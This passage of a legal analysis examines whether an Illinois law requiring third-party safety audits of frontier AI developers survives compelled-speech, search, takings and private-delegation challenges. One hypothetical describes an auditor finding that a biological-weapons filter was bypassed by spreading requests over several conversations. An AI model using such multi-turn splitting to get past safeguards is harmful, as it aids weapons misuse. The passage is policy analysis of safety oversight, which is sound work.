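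Scope 3 covers the emissions of a company's suppliers, customers and other outsiders. The court held that a company's report on others' conduct is too loosely connected to its own business to be commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied and the requirement probably failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have had to rely on data from its suppliers or on industry averages. The court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates.

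SB 261 failed for a reason that matters more to AI developers. It required companies to predict how future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation might affect them, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. The majority called this "a speculative and contested policy question" and held that the whole law was probably unconstitutional.

If courts treat AI safety in the same way, a statement that a developer ran its novice trial in March resembles a Scope 1 figure, because it reports a past fact about the company's own operations. A forecast that the next model is unlikely to help terrorists looks more like the disclosures required by SB 261. California had also argued that the laws would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court rejected this interest because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.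 Illinois would likewise need examples of developers misleading the public about safety.

SB 253 also requires companies to have an independent third party check their emissions figures. The business groups' case was mainly about what companies must report, so the ruling does not settle whether the outside check itself raises a speech problem. But a law that requires both public reporting and an outside check has so far at least partly survived a First Amendment challenge.

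The Ninth Circuit's ruling on SB 253 may not last. The vote was 2 to 1, and Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented, would have blocked the entire law. He argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed, a public AI safety audit would be hard to classify as commercial speech, because the main argument for doing so is that customers and investors find it useful. The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest of the law. If it can't, the emissions reports that the appeals court approved could also be blocked.

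### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first compelled-speech case about AI itself concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a general summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, claiming that the law unlawfully compels speech and takes its trade secrets. The speech claim is the greater threat to other AI laws. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that xAI wants to limit *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. He argues that accepting this limit would cast doubt on the safety disclosures in California and New York and on many ordinary financial and health rules.

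Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market. xAI had argued that California was really trying to root out bias in AI, which would make the subject controversial, citing a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal answered that the passage came from a supporter's testimony and that no provision of the statute requires information about bias.

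He was more cautious about the test. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only in cases about misleading advertising, and he applied *Central Hudson* instead. He thought it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

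xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California argued that the law gives consumers facts they need to choose between AI models, and added: "That is classic commercial speech." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page describes a brief on the same side. It is a notable ally for the state, because the institute exists to defend free speech and often does so against governments.

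The judges heard the case on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosures. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had not ruled by November 28.

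A win for California would only partly help Illinois. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* observes that even intermediate scrutiny, the test Bernal used, gives companies a stronger basis to sue over such laws and perhaps delay them. The analogy is also imperfect because a training data summary is for people choosing a model, while the Illinois Act mainly protects people who could die in an attack and may never have used the model. Illinois can truthfully say that business customers care whether a supplier keeps its safety promises, but the legislature did not pass the Act for that reason.

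### Three duties put to the tests

A duty to send the audit report to the state in confidence, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is the safest under the First Amendment. Under the reasoning in *Full Value*, it would hardly count as compelled speech. Under *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the First Amendment would still apply, but an auditor's account of which tests a company ran is far more factual than a company's opinion on content that might harm children. The state also needs the information to enforce the law, and the company would have little to object to if the report isn't published. Confidentiality does not remove every First Amendment risk, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required charities to give California their donor lists in confidence. But those donors had reason to fear exposure, and an AI company's test records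 raise no comparable concern.

Illinois requires publication of a redacted report written by the auditor, which is the harder case. A court would probably divide the report into parts. If the auditor writes that the developer promised six novice trials, ran five, and skipped the one for its most capable model, a judge could fairly easily classify that passage as commercial speech and uphold the duty to publish it under *Central Hudson*. The finding that the developer "has substantially complied" requires more judgment, but the auditor measures compliance partly against the developer's own promises. The auditor's recommendations and assessment of the company's internal controls are the most vulnerable to challenge, because they are opinions about how a company should run itself. The publication requirement as a whole would probably survive in a court that followed the climate ruling, but probably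 not in one that adopted Judge Bennett's view.

A duty to publish the developer's own judgment of catastrophic risk is the most likely to be struck down. California's SB 53 already requires public disclosures about risk assessment. To state how likely its model is to contribute to a mass killing, a developer must predict what criminals will do and how well its safeguards will hold. People who accept the same test results disagree about both. Under strict scrutiny, a state would have a stronger interest than California had in SB 261, because preventing mass death is as compelling as any state interest. The state would still have to explain why it could not test the models itself or regulate dangerous ones directly.

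The state's best defense is to describe the duty as disclosure of risk assessments that many developers already make. *X Corp.* suggests that a state may make a company disclose its existing policies. A law that requires developers to publish their existing assessments is easier to defend than one that requires them to state how great the danger is. SB 53 and the Illinois Act fall somewhere between, because they let developers choose their own thresholds but require them to have a framework that covers catastrophic risk.

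If a court blocked the duty to publish frameworks, audits would be less useful to the public, even if the ruling didn't mention audits. An auditor could still compare a developer's conduct with its unpublished framework, but people reading that the developer had kept its promises wouldn't know what it had promised.

### Whose speech is an auditor's finding?

Suppose an audit report says that a developer's biological testing was careless. The auditor wrote that criticism, but Illinois makes the developer display it on its own website. The auditor has little ground to object, because it took the job voluntarily and knew what the law required it to report. The developer could object that the state is forcing it to carry someone else's criticism.

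The Supreme Court has decided similar questions both ways. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), it held that California could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), it held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because people would not take the recruiters' message for the school's own. Illinois would point out that its developers choose their own auditors, whereas the utility had to carry the newsletter of a group that opposed it. The report is also confined to the developer's own conduct, and the developer can post a rebuttal beside it. A summary differs from the report if the developer has to write it, because the developer must then describe in its own words findings that it may dispute.

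An audit requirement can lose most of its effect if it is tied to a label that a court strikes down. In 2010 Congress told listed companies to trace certain minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to have their reports independently audited, and some had to say publicly that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The federal appeals court in Washington struck down only that compelled description, in 2014 and again in 2015, because it forced a company to confess moral responsibility for a war. But staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission then announced that no company needed an audit unless it chose to call a product conflict free, even though no court had found the audit requirement unconstitutional. The Illinois audit does not depend on a label in this way, and the phrase "substantially complied"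 does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

South Carolina may produce the first ruling on a law that requires a public report from an outside auditor. Its children's design code, signed on February 5, 2026, regulates online services that minors are likely to use. National Law Review's *South Carolina's Audit Obligations Under the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) explains that each covered business must hire an independent auditor every year and send the report to the attorney general, who posts it on the state's website. The report covers nine subjects, including how the service uses children's data and which algorithms recommend content to them. The first reports were due on July 1, 2026.

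NetChoice (2026) asked a federal court to block the whole law as a violation of free speech and as unconstitutionally vague. The governor and the attorney general opposed the request in April (McMaster and Wilson, 2026, *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). No ruling appears to have been published. If NetChoice wins, Illinois will have a good argument that the case is different, because a report on how a platform recommends videos touches its editorial choices about other people's speech, while a check on whether a laboratory ran its tests does not. If South Carolina wins, the precedent will be more useful to Illinois, because South Carolina's audits reach further into protected speech than those in Illinois.

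### What a court in Illinois would follow

Most of these rulings come from the Ninth Circuit. Seventh Circuit precedent would govern a suit over the Illinois Act, and the most relevant case there is *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), which Illinois lost. The court blocked a state law that required shops to put a large "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. Illinois compared the sticker to a health warning and relied on *Zauderer*. The court replied that whether a game is sexually explicit is much more a matter of opinion than whether a product contains a particular chemical. It applied strict scrutiny to the sticker and also rejected a requirement that shops post signs and hand out brochures about the industry's rating system.

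The same court was more receptive to factual notices in *Doe v. Rokita* (2022), where it upheld Indiana's requirement that abortion providers tell patients their options for disposing of fetal remains. It treated the notice as truthful information connected to the patient's own choice. The decision shows that a factual notice can survive in the Seventh Circuit even when the subject is abortion, but it concerned what medical providers tell their patients, not what companies tell the public.

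These cases draw roughly the same line between fact and opinion as the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling. They do not decide whether a large company's report on its own safety practices is commercial speech. A developer would compare the auditor's conclusions to the sticker, and Illinois would compare the list of tests to the chemical. Illinois has the stronger argument as long as the report mostly records what the company did.

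### Drafting choices and what they cost

The simplest change would be to let the state publish the audit report, as South Carolina does. Illinois officials already receive the redacted copy and could post it on their website. The developer would no longer have to display someone else's criticism of itself. Readers would lose nothing as long as officials posted the whole document promptly.

A legislature can also gather more evidence. Illinois could collect cases in which a developer's safety claim turned out to be wrong, and ask insurers and business customers whether they would use audit reports. Gathering this evidence would not reduce the information the public receives, and the climate ruling suggests that it helps. Legislators should be careful about what goes into the official record, given how xAI used a remark about bias in a legislative analysis.

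Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. An audit law could follow this advice by requiring the auditor to list each promised test, say whether it took place, and name the model version and the date. The auditor could give an opinion of the company's controls in a confidential annex for the state. The public version would be easier to defend but less useful to most readers. A biologist can see from a list that two days of red-teaming is too little, but a journalist or a customer may need the auditor to say so.

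A law could instead require developers to publish only the policies they already have. This follows the hint in *X Corp.* and avoids making a company answer the state's questions about risk. But a developer that had never written a policy on biological weapons would have nothing to publish and no promise for an auditor to check, so the companies the public most needs to know about might disclose the least.

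Keeping the entire report confidential would reduce the risk further but remove most of the public benefit. Although officials could still act on what they read, everyone else would again have to trust the developer's own account of its tests.

Sokhansanj and Arnold also recommend connecting disclosures to AI products and services, because courts are more likely to treat speech as commercial when it helps people choose what to buy. For a frontier developer, this could mean limiting the public report to models on the market. The public would then learn nothing from the audit about models the company uses only internally, even though one of those could be its most capable.

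## Access to trade secrets and internal systems

A developer that wanted to resist an order to let an auditor read confidential files would turn to the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and to the Fifth, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. Both protect companies, and both limit the states as well as the federal government. The First Amendment has little to do with such an order.

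A search occurs when the government intrudes on something a person or business can reasonably expect to keep private, or enters their property to gather information. A taking occurs when the government seizes property or regulates it so severely that the effect is the same as seizing it. A court will stop an unreasonable search, but it will normally let a taking go ahead if the owner can sue for compensation.

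A developer could describe almost anything a safety auditor wants to see as either a trade secret or part of its internal systems. Internal test results are private papers, and publishing them could save a competitor months of work. An unreleased model shows what the company will sell next. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the most sensitive because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

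### When a private auditor acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company that voluntarily hires an auditor has no claim against the state. But a private party's search can count as a government search if the government requires or encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to take blood and urine samples from their crews after serious accidents. The Supreme Court treated these tests as government searches even though private companies carried them out. It treated tests that the rules merely permitted the same way, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and wanted to see the results. The Court upheld all the tests as reasonable, given the danger to the public.

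A developer would say that Illinois has enlisted auditors in the same way. Illinois would answer that the railroad workers had no say in who tested them, while a developer picks its auditor, writes the security rules and removes its secrets before any official reads the report. In *United States v. Feffer* (1987), the Seventh Circuit mainly considered whether the government knew of and accepted the intrusion, and whether the private person meant to help law enforcement or serve his own ends. The first consideration favors the developer, since the legislature ordered the audit. The second is less clear, because the auditor works for a fee but may provide evidence for a case by the attorney general. A legislature would be wise to assume that the Fourth Amendment applies.

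If Illinois chose the auditor, set his questions and received his full findings, there would be little doubt that he was effectively a state inspector. The federally licensed IVOs in the FRONTIER Act are closer to this than to the actual Illinois auditor. Treating an auditor as a government inspector would require the access to be reasonable, but it would not make the examination unlawful.

### What a business can demand before it opens its records

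Reasonable access usually requires a neutral review of the demand before any penalty, a safeguard that was missing in *Patel*, the Los Angeles hotel case. With that safeguard, the city could have used an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records, without a warrant or any evidence of wrongdoing. The Court expected few hotels to object. Officers who feared that a hotel would alter its register could guard it until the review.

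The Illinois Act mostly meets this standard. No official can walk into a laboratory or arrest anyone for refusing an auditor, and the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty over the audit. A developer that withheld a file could therefore argue to a judge that the auditor didn't reasonably need it. But the developer would have to refuse first and risk a penalty if the judge disagreed. The legislature could remove this weakness by letting a judge settle disputes over access before any penalty applies. Such a procedure would be essential if the state appointed the auditor.

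The amount of material demanded also matters. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked an ordinance that made home-rental platforms hand over data on their New York listings every month. The city wanted the data to catch illegal rentals, but the judge thought such a sweeping and regular demand was probably an unreasonable search. A law that made developers send the state all their test logs each month would invite the same objection. An auditor's request for the logs behind particular promises would be less open to that objection.

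### Whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry

A state can skip the prior review if the business belongs to a closely regulated industry, whose owners have less reason to expect privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection but set conditions for others like it. The state must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation. The statute must also limit when, where and what officials may inspect, to give the owner protection comparable to a warrant's.

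The exception is narrow. In *Patel* the Court said it had placed only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, despite their licenses and sanitation rules, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

Frontier AI has a stronger claim than hotels to count as a closely regulated industry because it is more dangerous, at least if one accepts the legislature's view of catastrophic risk. It has almost no history of regulation, but that may not disqualify it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court warned against looking only at how long an industry has been regulated, since a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. However, a nuclear plant needs a federal license and has government inspectors on site, while a large AI developer in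 Illinois files a disclosure statement and pays a fee.

Necessity is also hard to show. Police have reason to surprise a junkyard because stolen parts can disappear overnight, but an annual audit is scheduled in advance. A developer might destroy embarrassing test records, though a duty to preserve them would remove most of that risk. Frontier AI therefore probably does not qualify for the exception today, although years of licensing and inspection could change that. Illinois can manage without the exception, but a state would need it to send its own examiners unannounced.

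### When disclosure takes property

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) notes that a company can more easily claim this protection for a specific recipe than for a general description, which reveals less.

The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given federal regulators health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and the government wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted each item:

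| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Notice that the government could use and disclose the data | No |

For most other regulation, courts use the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). They consider the owner's economic loss, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner invested while reasonably expecting the rules to stay the same.

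Massachusetts lost under this test in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The state required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The lead opinion of the federal appeals court in Boston weighed the destruction of valuable recipes against a weakly supported health benefit and found a taking. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but preferred a simpler rule. According to xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), he saw "no principled reason" not to treat the loss of a trade secret as a taking without any balancing. The brief urges the Supreme Court to adopt the same rule.

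Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had accepted it in return for approval of its pesticides. The lead opinion rejected the comparison. The Supreme Court later took a similarly narrow view of *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it observed that the raisins at issue were not dangerous pesticides. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon has more in common with a dangerous pesticide, which helps Illinois's case.

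A more recent case favors the states. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report their costs and prices, and lets officials publish even trade secrets if the public interest calls for it. A trial judge held that publication under this exception would be a taking, though the property law blog Inverse Condemnation notes that Oregon had never published a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit reversed in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh (*Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, 2025). According to xAI, the court reasoned that companies in a highly regulated market should expect such laws. The drug industry, which lost, claims in its petition to the Supreme Court that manufacturers can now never bring a takings claim (PhRMA, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*,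 2026).

xAI objects in its brief that Monsanto also worked in a heavily regulated industry and still had a valid claim. That is true of the data covered by the government's promise. But the brief does not mention the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, for which Monsanto had no claim because it knew the rules.

A developer could also challenge the auditor's presence on its premises as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it gave union organizers a right to enter farms. But the Court added that ordinary health and safety inspections generally would not count as takings. The Illinois Act is further protected because it requires access to materials, and the developer itself may insist on showing them at its own offices.

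### xAI's takings claim against AB 2013

xAI made both kinds of takings argument against California's training data law. It said that the law destroyed its trade secrets outright and, failing that, that the law interfered with them too severely under *Penn Central*. AB 2013 is a good target for such a claim. It requires public summaries on twelve topics, contains no exception for trade secrets, and covers models released since 2022, more than two years before the state enacted it.

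Judge Bernal rejected xAI's claim in March 2026 without deciding whether a law like this could take property. He accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI had described the AI industry in general terms rather than its own data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he noted that the complaint never alleged that xAI used unique datasets or distinctive methods of cleaning them. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his finding that xAI was unlikely to win "based on the Complaint as pled". xAI could return with a more specific claim and describe its secrets to the judge under seal. That claim may be difficult to make, because xAI has already posted a summary that it says reveals no secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted theirs.

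### Why notice and confidentiality matter

Illinois is in a stronger position than California. Governor Pritzker signed the Act almost 18 months before the audit duty begins, so a developer that designs a new biological test in 2027 knows that an auditor may read the results. This notice helps the state less with secrets that a company developed before 2026 and still uses. A state also cannot defeat every claim by announcing its plans early. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a landowner could challenge a restriction even though it was in force before he acquired the land.

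Confidentiality probably protects Illinois more than notice does. A trade secret remains secret when the auditor who reads it must keep it confidential, and the developer can remove trade secrets before publication. Sokhansanj calls the similar redaction clause in California's SB 53 a safety valve. In Illinois, the auditor's notes and working papers are also exempt from public records requests if they reach state officials, and the state may not reveal trade secrets in its own annual reports. A state that breaks such a promise may have to pay compensation, as *Monsanto* shows, but a developer could rarely stop an audit because the state might break its promise. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should not block a taking while the owner has an adequate way to get compensation.

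### A safeguard that fails

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model until a filter catches at least 95 of every 100 test requests for help with a biological weapon. The auditor finds that the filter caught only 70 of every 100 when testers spread their requests over several conversations, and that the company released the model anyway. The auditor's report describes all of this, along with how the filter works and how the testers got past it.

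The developer may clearly remove the trick, because publishing it would endanger the public. It may also remove the filter's design if competitors would profit from it. The score is harder to classify. If customers leave because they learn that the filter failed, the developer loses sales without revealing a secret that a competitor could use. The developer might reply that knowing which methods fail is valuable to a rival engineer, and trade secret law does sometimes protect such knowledge. A judge should be more willing to accept that argument for a detailed breakdown of the results than for a statement that the filter missed its target.

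Public safety is a better reason for the developer to hide the failure. Until engineers repair the filter, attackers could use even that one sentence to find the weakness. The Act gives the developer 30 days to publish the report, and the repair could take longer. But the Act sets no deadline for the developer to restore a passage once the danger is over.

The public might then see a blank paragraph with a note that it concerned safeguards and that the developer removed it for public safety. A reader could not tell whether the filter had failed badly or had worked well and had a confidential design. The attorney general would receive the same blank paragraph. If the filter had missed its target, the developer still could not lawfully claim in its summary that the filter had met it, but somebody would have to discover that the claim was false.

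A legislature could require the developer to publish which promise it broke, the model involved and the date of the test, but let it withhold the method. If revealing the failure itself would be dangerous, the developer could redact it until it is repaired or a fixed period ends. Similarly, software security researchers often give a company around 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An official with the full report could check whether the remaining redactions were justified. The FRONTIER Act would allow this check, but Illinois does not.

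### The security objection

The other argument against access is that it makes a dangerous technology easier to steal. *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that trade groups warned the Illinois audits could expose sensitive systems. An auditor is one more person whom a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack, and the auditor's firm may have weaker computer security than the developer. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. A firm that audited all the leading developers would be an especially attractive target.

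Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a company's systems). They propose showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarize or analyze material too sensitive even for that. The Illinois Act already allows the first approach, since it lets the developer forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything.

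The comparison with financial audits is imperfect, because material leaked from an AI developer could help someone make a weapon, unlike a leaked balance sheet. But this objection is mainly about auditors taking copies. An auditor can read the log at the company's office to check whether a developer ran a promised test, and can question the model on the company's own machines if necessary, so he doesn't need to take the weights away.

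The precautions also make the audit less reliable. An auditor who may not take notes has to remember hundreds of test results, and a colleague who doubts his conclusion has no working papers to check. The Act does not require such restrictions to leave the auditor able to do his job. The developer could let him keep his notes in a locked room on its premises, where a second auditor could read them.

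## Giving decisions to private auditors and to agencies

After reading a developer's files, an auditor must decide whether the developer kept its promises. The developer could argue that only the government may make that decision, and that Illinois had no right to give it to a private firm. Lawyers call this problem private delegation. It arises when a law gives a private body power that belongs to government, such as deciding what other people must do or punishing them when they don't.

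Hiring an expert is delegation only if someone has to follow the expert's advice. If a city pays an engineer to inspect a bridge and the mayor closes the bridge after reading the report, the mayor has made the decision. The engineer would be making it if an ordinance closed the bridge whenever the engineer called it unsafe and no official could reopen it.

### From coal mines to racehorses

The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let companies make rules for their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which private boards proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld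 that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

Courts must sometimes first decide whether a body is private. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write punctuality standards jointly with a federal agency. If the two disagreed, an arbitrator could impose Amtrak's version. Freight railroads, which own most of the track, sued and won in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out that ruling because Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court struck the arrangement down again in 2016, this time because a self-interested company was regulating its competitors. In 2018 the appeals court solved the problem by removing the arbitration clause, so Amtrak could no longer get a standard adopted without the agency's consent.

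Congress had also described the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, as a private nonprofit. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that it was part of the government. The Supreme Court held that its members had too much protection against dismissal, removed some of that protection, and left the board in operation. A challenger to a powerful body that the law calls private can therefore argue either that it lacks the agency supervision a private body needs, or that it is actually public and its leaders are not appointed and removable as government officers must be.

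In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court again considered the role of a private body and upheld it. A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and it makes the financial projections the commission uses to calculate what each carrier owes. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, summarizes the Court's reasons: the commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and could revise its projections before they took effect.

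Judge Duncan wrote that opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, in a dispute over the regulation of horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to question those rules. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to change or cancel any rule. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

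They disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and sue, all without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine afterward, but it has no role when the Authority seeks an injunction in court. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's review of fines comes too late. Duncan gives the example of a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC declined to review the case.

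The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). His court reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement through its rulemaking power. Duncan answered that an agency cannot use a regulation to take back powers that Congress gave to someone else. Duncan's court has put its ruling on hold, and both sides are taking cases to the Supreme Court. One petition, which Supreme Court Report listed as pending in September 2026, argues that the Authority is public enough that the Constitution's rules on appointing officers apply to its directors.

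All these courts ask whether a public body supervises the private one and can overrule it. The Sixth Circuit accepts supervision by an agency that could take control if it chose to. The Fifth Circuit requires the statute itself to give the agency control before the private decision hurts anyone.

### A report, a veto and a moving standard

The Illinois audit passes either version of the test. The auditor cannot fine the developer, sue it or order it to change anything. The attorney general may ignore a damning report, and a judge hearing a penalty case decides independently what the Act requires.

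A developer might object that the auditor's reading of the Act will become the law in practice, because companies will do what their auditors want to avoid publishing a finding that they broke the law. But companies also follow their tax lawyers' advice, and nobody thinks tax lawyers hold government power. The objection would be stronger if the legislature made a clean audit report a complete defense, because a private firm could then excuse violations.

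The developer has a somewhat better argument about access. Duncan treats the decision to investigate as a government power, and the auditor decides which files to request. But an auditor has no subpoena power, and only a court can penalize a developer that refuses.

The licensed IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would have more influence but still no veto over a release. Under the text published by the U.S. House, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can suspend the model. An IVO that finds a violation can refer it to prosecutors but cannot punish it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, praises it for letting outside experts "take ownership of technical decision-making". A challenger would quote that phrase, and the government would reply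 that the Under Secretary approves each IVO's methods and can order a new assessment to check its findings.

The weakest point is a provision requiring the Under Secretary to define when a developer must take corrective action. If the regulation made every IVO recommendation binding, the IVO would be giving orders to developers. The Under Secretary could avoid this by ruling on each disputed recommendation before it becomes binding.

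Suppose Congress went further and barred the release of any model that an IVO had not approved, and an IVO refused a model because it gave novices too much help in a weapons trial. The developer would lose sales every week. If no official could overrule the IVO, the law would almost certainly be unconstitutional. If the developer could appeal to the Under Secretary afterward, the Sixth Circuit might accept the law, but the Fifth Circuit probably would not, because the IVO would already have stopped the release. The safest design would have the IVO recommend a refusal and the Under Secretary issue it within a few days. Congress would have to put this in the statute, since the Fifth Circuit would not let the agency add it later.

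A statute can also delegate power by adopting a private group's standards. A legislature that adopts an existing edition has chosen the contents itself, but if it also adopts all future editions, the group can change the law by revising its document. In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), a federal rule required actuaries to follow a private actuarial board's standards when certifying the rates that states pay Medicaid insurers. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rule because the health department had reviewed the standards and kept the final say over the contracts. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, but three justices said that it should consider the issue in a suitable case.

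The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "best practices", and the federal bill has a similar clause. Neither names a group that controls those practices. This helps against a delegation claim, because a challenger cannot point to a private body that received the power, but it also means that nobody can look up what "best practices" requires.

### What Illinois law adds

The federal rule on private delegation comes partly from the clauses that give legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President, which do not govern how a state divides its own powers. A developer suing Illinois would have to rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee. The Supreme Court applied that guarantee in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), where a Seattle ordinance barred a trustee from building a home for elderly poor people unless two-thirds of the neighboring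 owners agreed. The Court objected that the neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons and that no official could review their refusal.

An auditor who worked for a rival developer would raise the same concern. The Illinois Act's rule on financial interests does not prevent an auditor from owning shares in the developer's competitor. But the developer can choose a different auditor, and the auditor's report binds nobody. If the state appointed auditors or gave their findings legal force, it would need a stricter rule.

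The Illinois Constitution separately limits how the General Assembly may delegate its power. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court let the state's insurance director write a standard fire policy. The court said that a statute must identify the people and activities that may be regulated, the harm to be prevented, and the general means available to prevent it. Two years later, in *Thygesen v. Callahan*, the court struck down a provision that told an official to set maximum check-cashing fees but did not identify the harm the limits should prevent.

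These cases concern power given to officials, and a court might be stricter about private bodies. But SB 315 identifies the companies it covers, defines catastrophic risk in detail, and describes the report that the auditor must write. If the state's emergency management agency later adopted a private audit standard by regulation, Illinois's administrative procedure statute would require the regulation to name a dated edition and exclude later ones, so the agency would have to amend its rule to adopt a newer edition.

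A developer could not use the Illinois Constitution to get an injunction from a federal judge, because the Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) that federal courts may not order state officials to obey state law. The developer would have to make this argument in Illinois courts.

### Penalties under a standard nobody has written

Even if Illinois delegated nothing, a developer could object that it cannot tell what the Act requires. Due process forbids a state to punish people under a law so vague that they have to guess at its meaning or that officials can punish whomever they like. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), Oklahoma threatened contractors with fines and jail if they paid less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Wages varied from one job to the next, and the Supreme Court held the law too vague to enforce.

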